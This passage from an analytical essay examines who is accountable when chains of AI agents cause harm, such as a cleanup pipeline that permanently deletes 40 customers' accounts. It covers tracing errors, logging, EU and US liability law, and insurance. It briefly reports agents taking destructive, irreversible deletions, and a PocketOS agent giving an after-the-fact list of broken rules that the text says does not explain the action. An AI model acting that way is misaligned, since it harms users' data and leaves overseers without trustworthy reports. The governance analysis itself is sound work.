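A simpler approach is to compare what enters and leaves each stage. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this with three agents that in turn planned, answered and reviewed multiple-choice questions. Each time an answer changed, he recorded whether the agent had fixed an earlier mistake or made a correct answer wrong. If the final answer was wrong, he traced it to the stage that had introduced the uncorrected error. This works because every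 question has a known answer. The duplicate-accounts company has no answer key, but a program could still report that 40 labels entered the orchestrator and none came out.

Barrak also compared loose handoffs with ones in a fixed format. The fixed format improved accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of models and tests, by as much as 36 percentage points, and reduced it slightly in five. Clearer handoffs may therefore prevent some errors as well as making others easier to trace. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, which are much tidier than customer records, so the improvement may not carry over.

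### Degree of responsibility

Once an investigation has established who did what, it may find several people whose choices contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure each contribution. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this party's choice alone decided the outcome. A party that did not contribute at all scores 0.

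Suppose two engineers approved the deletion. If the rule required both approvals, either engineer could have stopped it by refusing. Nothing else has to change, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If one approval was enough, one engineer's refusal would have made no difference while the other still approved. The other engineer's decision has to change first, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

| Approval rule | Who approved | *k* for each approver | Degree of responsibility |
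|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two | Both | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any two of three | All three | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of five | All five | 4 | 1/5 |

The two engineers in the top row together score 2, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. The scores also allow a more precise answer to the excuse "someone else would have approved it anyway". The fact that someone else would have approved can lower a person's score but can't bring it to zero. Calculating the score requires knowing the approval rule that applied at the time, which is another reason to keep the rules in the log.

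The measure depends only on how the choices combined to cause the outcome, not on what people knew or what their duties were. An engineer who carefully read a misleading screen gets the same score as one who clicked without looking. In the original example, which has only one approver, the second engineer scores 1. The tool owner also scores 1, because a recoverable copy would have saved the accounts, as does the orchestrator, because the labels would have saved them too. Since all three have the same score, the measure doesn't help the company decide whom to hold to account.

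Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she believed when she acted. Suppose the second engineer thought there was a 2 percent chance that the list included accounts belonging to separate people. Her degree of blame for their loss would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If the screen had marked 40 matches as doubtful and she had put the chance at 90 percent, her degree of blame would be 0.9. We can also calculate blame from the beliefs she should have had, so that carelessness is no defence. This resembles Thompson's view that ignorance excuses a person only if it wasn't negligent. Nobody can measure such beliefs precisely, but the record of what she saw is the best evidence of what she could reasonably have believed.

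### What a log can't establish, and what it costs

Asking the agents for their reasons won't fill the gaps. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules, is not evidence of what produced the action. Messages that an agent wrote *before* acting are still worth keeping, because they may have influenced an approver.

Rerunning the chain is a better test. Chen and colleagues let an agent restart failed runs from a chosen step after changing something, which raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. The company could restart the deletion subagent on a copy of the database, with the labels restored to its instructions. A model may act differently each time, so one rerun is weak evidence. But if the subagent spared the 40 accounts in 18 of 20 runs with the labels and in none without them, the company would have good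 evidence that losing the labels mattered.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. The full record of the deletion would include names, addresses and dates of birth for up to 2,400 accounts, some belonging to people whose data the company believed it had erased. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logging conflicts with data-protection rules that require companies to keep no more data than they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction and hashes, but have not established which of these would preserve enough information for an audit. A hash can prove that a list hasn't changed, but it can't show what an approver could have noticed in it. In this case, the log could store "date of birth differs: yes" for each doubtful pair instead of the dates themselves.

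Logs also cost money to store and more to examine. On the long runs in LongRCA, checking every step in turn with DeepSeek's model used about 950,000 tokens (fragments of words) per run. CoLFA used about 22,000 and was more accurate. Even with CoLFA, few companies will analyse every run. The law may also require some companies to keep their logs for a set period.

Solozobov describes three levels of record, from a few required fields to a complete trace, so that a company can keep more detail about the decisions that matter most. Choosing the level separately for each action would fail here, because the labels disappeared in a routine message between two agents that nobody would have marked as important. The company could instead keep everything until the run ends, then delete most of the detail if no action was irreversible. But a run that only read customer data would then leave little record,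 which is a problem if someone later suspects a leak.

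## Who answers in law and by contract

A customer can learn from a complete log how the company lost her account, but not who owes her anything. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, give companies duties before anything goes wrong. Others determine who pays afterwards. Most of those are older rules about products, negligence and personal data that courts and lawmakers are now adapting to AI.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

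The AI Act of 2024 gives most of its duties to two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that one organization can be both. The company with the duplicate accounts probably is, because although it bought a model and a framework, it assembled the chain itself for its own use, and the Act counts that as putting a system into service.

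The heaviest duties cover only high-risk systems. Three articles matter most for oversight.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it |
| 25, the value chain | Providers, their suppliers, and anyone who changes a system | Take on the provider's duties after certain changes, and share what a provider needs in order to comply |
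| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

Under Article 14 the provider must make oversight possible, and under Article 26 the deployer must staff it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The second engineer had the authority, but the approval screen didn't show the one fact she needed, which would be a design fault. If the Act covered the deletion, the company's failure as provider would come before any question of whether she had failed as overseer. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart with her name on it would not show whether she could have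 opened the list.

Article 25 deals with companies that change someone else's system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways to become a provider: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

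Suppliers of models, tools and components must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access they will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Under the amendments, breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these three articles applies yet. The amendments, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as published and the rest as still in development.

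### Would the duplicate accounts count as high-risk?

The chain is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A shop's customer records belong to none of these, and the chain isn't part of a regulated product. The company would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but Articles 14, 25 and 26 would not protect the 40 customers.

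Suppose instead that a public agency used the same chain to remove duplicate applications for housing benefit. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It also exempts narrow procedural tasks. One example in recital 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is a system "used to detect duplicates among a large number of applications". The search subagent, considered on its own, might therefore be exempt.

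The chain as a whole probably would not, because it also deletes applications, and 40 households would lose their claims without anyone considering them. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines assess linked agents as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so companies can't escape the rules by splitting a system up. Adding a human approver doesn't change the classification either. Assessing the agents together suits chains well, since the original loss came from the combination of a search, a handoff and a deletion. But the guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

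Under the draft, if a vendor presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Vendors therefore have a good reason to exclude them throughout their contracts and advertising. If the agency builds its benefits chain on an agent despite such an exclusion, it becomes the provider and takes on the most duties, even though the vendor may not owe it the documentation or testing access it would need to understand the agent.

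### A chain that nobody designed in full

Under the AI Act, a provider is expected to describe a system before anyone uses it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the ordinary rules apply, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but do not define it.

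Suppose the agency's orchestrator selects another company's address-checking agent during a run. Nobody at the agency chose that company, so nobody signed the written agreement that Article 25 requires. The agency can comply by limiting the orchestrator to suppliers that have already signed, but then it can't freely find new agents as needed. That seems a reasonable trade-off for decisions about housing benefit.

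Behaviour that changes after the provider has assessed the system is a harder problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company that has drawn a control structure already has much of this inventory. It could list the subagents by role, as it would for hazard analysis, and forbid any role not on the list.

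### What the customers could claim in Europe

For the original 40 customers, data protection law is probably more useful than the AI Act. If the company is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to guard personal data against accidental loss and to be able to restore access after an incident, which is hard when the data has been permanently deleted and there is no backup. The customers can claim compensation from the company unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If several companies are responsible for the same harmful processing, each is liable for the whole damage and must then recover the others' shares itself. So the customers wouldn't have to find out which agent dropped the labels. But they would have to prove actual damage, and a court may not award much for a lost list of past purchases.

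*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text settled that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

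Suppose a woman buys an agent to tidy her laptop, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. She can now claim for the destruction of private data. She has to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. If the agent's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The developer of a model inside the agent can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

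A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. This helps a claimant less if the manufacturer never kept a log, because it has to disclose only the evidence it has. The claimant would then depend on the separate presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

The duplicate accounts fit the directive less well. An order history is a private record for the customer but a business record for the shop, so a court might not treat it as private data. The company also never sold its chain to the customers, so they would have to sue the makers of the model, the framework or the tool, whose products worked roughly as described. PocketOS could not claim under the directive because only natural persons can.

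In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished their national laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had only begun. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

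Some differences will remain after every state has acted. The directive lets manufacturers escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but states may depart from this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it with one exception. Matthias's philosophical question about machines whose errors nobody could foresee may therefore have different legal answers in the two countries. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that court decisions will take some time to clarify the new rules.

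### American law and its single agent

In the United States, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". If the second engineer approved the list carelessly, the customers could sue the company.

The rule doesn't apply straightforwardly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. A customer would therefore usually have to show that a person or company was negligent, for example in setting up the chain.

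A party is negligent if it owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

This is close to the test for whether a checkpoint is worth having, though that test also accounts for the dangerous actions the checkpoint will miss. A company that skipped a $30 review that would have avoided $200 of expected loss would have a weak defence. Its customers would still face an obstacle, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

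In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that these frameworks assume one principal directing one agent. Her example is an agent from Company X that hands work to an agent from Company Y, which calls a third from Company Z, with the harm coming from their interaction. She finds that three doctrines fail:

- The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here, the orchestrator chose them during the run, and it is unclear whether its developer "assembled" the product.
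- *Respondeat superior* needs a principal who authorised the action, but no person authorised this combination of agents.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but a claimant has to show what each contributed, and most systems keep no record of what passed between the agents.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As worded, it denies that defence to all three companies, although Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which of them can't use it. The law still lets defendants dispute causation and point to the fault of others, which is a more serious gap because X, Y and Z can each blame the other two.

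Srinivasan is right about the missing records, but she overstates how helpless courts would be without them. Someone decided to let the orchestrator choose outside agents, and a court can ask whether that decision was careful. American courts have also handled cases in which any of several people could have caused the harm. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A judge could treat X, Y and Z similarly, although, unlike a hospital team, they may never have worked together.

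She proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity traceable to its developer, and a statute that divides liability between developers. One version would presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The logging proposal would help under any liability rule. The presumption is more doubtful, because the deployer controls the customer records and the right to delete them, and the developer may know nothing about either.

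### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for its AI. The airline's website chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, while another page on the site said he couldn't. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved only one company, one chatbot and one customer.

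In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, the software company whose tools had screened his applications, instead of the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent under discrimination law, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. A vendor that performs a delegated task may therefore be directly liable.

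*Garcia v. Character Technologies* followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design. It also let the mother pursue claims against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. The case resembles Srinivasan's first problem, except that people at the companies had chosen the component beforehand. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026.

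Both American rulings only allowed claims to proceed, so neither establishes who was at fault. None of the three cases involved an agent that chose another company's agent during a task.

### Official guidance on naming accountable people

Singapore has taken a voluntary approach. In January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists its four steps: assess risks and limit agents' powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and inform and train users. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a guide to best practice, so it doesn't by itself decide who pays after a loss.

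The framework says that naming a person may not be enough. Computer Weekly quotes the regulator's warning that people tend "to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past", which makes it harder to hold them meaningfully accountable. The law firm Baker McKenzie says organisations should also give users a contact point for malfunctions and enough training to keep essential skills. A contact point could have brought the first complaint to someone able to restore the accounts, though it would have done little to prevent the deletion.

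The most detailed later guidance concerns the companies that build the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a voluntary code under which signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe, large-scale risks. A company that runs agents has no such obligation but could borrow the scheme:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it for the duplicate accounts |
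|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A member of the board |
| Ownership of the risk itself | Head of engineering |
| Support and monitoring | Engineer in charge of the company's agents |
| Assurance that the arrangements work | An auditor outside the engineering department |

The code also requires the company to give these people money, staff, information and computing resources. This requirement is more useful than a list of names, because an owner without the budget for a recoverable copy can do little about the risk. The second engineer isn't in the table because she carries out one check, and others are responsible for whether it works.

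### Who should bear the loss

Existing law leaves courts and legislators a good deal of choice about who is liable. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability rules should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it. At PocketOS that party was arguably Railway, which had already built a delay for deletions. For the duplicate accounts, it is probably the tool owner, who could have kept a copy for 30 days, or the company, which could have required one.

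The party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost differs from one failure to the next, and a court may misidentify it. The mistake does less harm if the liable party can bargain with the others. If the law makes the company pay, the company can refuse to buy a database tool that deletes data permanently, or pay extra for one that doesn't. The 40 customers can't negotiate with the tool owner or the model developer. This is a reason to make the deployer liable to outsiders first and let it recover money from its suppliers. That arrangement works poorly where a small company has to accept a large vendor's terms.

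A second choice is between negligence and strict liability, under which a party pays even if it was careful. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that both rules can lead to proper care, but that negligence encourages people to do too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose each clean-up of duplicate accounts is worth $150 to the company, and the $30 review lowers the customers' expected loss from $400 to $200.

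| Per clean-up | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | $150 | $150 |
| Cost of the review | $30 | $30 |
| Expected compensation the company pays | $0 | $200 |
| Company's net result | $120 gain | $80 loss |
| Expected loss left with customers | $200 | $0 |

If a court regards the review as sufficient care, the company gains from every clean-up and will run as many as it likes, even though each does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would stop the clean-ups or find a safer method, such as hiding accounts instead of erasing them. This matters for agents because they can easily repeat a task thousands of times, and a court that examines one approval is unlikely to ask whether the company should have run so many tasks.

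Strict liability has weaknesses too. It gives victims less reason to take care unless their own negligence reduces their compensation, so PocketOS might have worried even less about its backups. It also deters only parties that can pay. A start-up with $10,000 in the bank has little more reason to fear a $10 million claim than a $10,000 one.

When several parties are liable, the law also has to decide who bears the risk that one of them can't pay. Suppose a court divides a $4,000 loss between the company (50 percent), an outside data-cleaning service (30 percent) and the model developer (20 percent), and the service is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the customers receive $2,800. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $4,000 from the company or the developer. This protects the customers and gives a company a reason to check that its partners are solvent, but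 a wealthy developer with a small share may have to pay nearly all of the loss.

### Why a shared loss weakens care

Dividing a loss among everyone who contributed to it can leave each of them with too little reason to prevent it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed the general problem for people who share what they produce together, and the same reasoning applies to a shared loss.

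Suppose a precaution costs *K* and lowers the expected loss by *b*. It is worthwhile for everyone together if *b* > *K*. A party that bears a share *s* of the loss saves only *s* × *b*, so it will pay for the precaution only if

*s* × *b* > *K*.

The review costs $30 and avoids a $200 loss, so a party gains by paying for it only if it bears more than 15 percent of that loss. If ten parties share the loss equally, each would save only $20 by paying for the review, so none of them does. Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because at most six parties can each bear more than 15 percent. Holmström proved more generally that when the members of a group divide exactly what they jointly produce, and nobody can observe what each of them did, no division gives everyone the right incentive.

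One solution is to make the payments add up to more than the loss. If each of the ten parties had to pay the full $4,000, each would have good reason to buy the review. The customers should not receive $40,000, so the excess would go to someone outside the team, as a regulator's fine does. But the ten parties would then share a strong interest in concealing the loss.

The other solution is to observe what each party did. Under a negligence rule, a party that can prove it took proper care pays nothing, and the careless parties pay for the whole loss. Each party then weighs the cost of its own precaution against a much larger share of the loss. But this works only if a court can tell who took care. Srinivasan wants handoff records so that courts can divide fault after an accident. Holmström's result gives another reason to keep them, because parties have more reason to take care if they expect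 a court to see what they did.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies settle much of this between themselves before going to court. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid over some period. If a company pays a data-cleaning service $1,200 a year and the service's agent causes a $4,000 loss, a cap of one year's fees leaves the company to bear $2,800 of it. Like a bond set in proportion to the price, the cap can be much smaller than the loss. A liability firebreak, where one party accepts responsibility for everything further down the chain, gives little protection if a cap elsewhere in the contract removes most of that liability.

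The new product liability rules don't let a manufacturer exclude or limit an injured person's claim by contract, though companies can still divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Reed Smith recommends checking what agreements provide on indemnities, software updates and access to information needed in a lawsuit. A company using a chain of agents should also ask suppliers for their handoff logs and for notice before they change their models. Without the logs, it may be unable to use an indemnity because it can't prove whose agent made the mistake.

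Insurance helps when the liable party can't pay on its own. Reed Smith advises companies to reassess their product liability, cyber and professional policies, including cover for lost or corrupted data. They should also check for exclusions. Since January 2026, the standard wordings that the data company Verisk supplies to American insurers have included optional exclusions for generative AI, so a company's general liability policy may not cover an agent's actions.

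Full insurance can make a company less careful, just as bearing only a small share of the loss can, because a fully insured company saves nothing by keeping backups. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer or by charging less for good precautions. An insurer could, for example, require customers to keep backups that agents can't delete and to measure how often their approvers miss problems. But insurers need loss data to set fair prices, and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

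### Should the last approver pay?

There is a serious case for making the last approver liable. She is the last person who can prevent the loss, and she may be able to do so most easily, since refusing may only delay the work. Older negligence law had a similar idea, the "last clear chance". In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a wagon ran down a donkey that its owner had left on a public road with its forelegs tied. The wagon's owner had to pay because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. Making one person liable also avoids Holmström's problem, since she bears the whole loss, and victims can find her name on the approval record.

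But the donkey was in plain view, while the second engineer could not see the 40 doubtful matches. Punishing her for missing them would not make her more careful. She gains nothing from a clean-up, and even if she caught half the faulty lists, each approval would expose her to $200 of expected liability, so her safest course would be to approve nothing. The law would make her a moral crumple zone, liable for losses she couldn't pay if they were large. The tool owner and the company would bear none of the loss, so neither would have a financial reason to keep a copy of the accounts or improve her screen.

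Existing law mostly avoids this by letting the customers sue her employer. The company can still blame her internally, much as Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, and the prospect of being fired may affect her more than a lawsuit she is unlikely to face. A fair internal rule would hold her accountable for approving the list if the screen had clearly marked the doubtful pairs, and the screen's owner accountable if it hadn't.

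The case for holding the last approver liable is stronger when that approver is another company. Suppose the data-cleaning service finds the duplicates and asks the shop to approve the deletion. The shop benefits from the clean-up, can pay for a mistake, and can insist in the contract on seeing the doubtful matches. Its approval could reasonably move the loss from the service to the shop, but only for risks the service disclosed in its request. If the service's agent dropped the labels, the loss would stay with the service.

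Because such a rule rewards disclosure, a cautious service might attach a long list of possible risks to every request. The contract should therefore count a risk as disclosed only if the request identifies the affected accounts. The loss would pass to the shop if the service listed the 40 pairs with their different dates of birth, but not if it wrote only that "some matches may be inaccurate."
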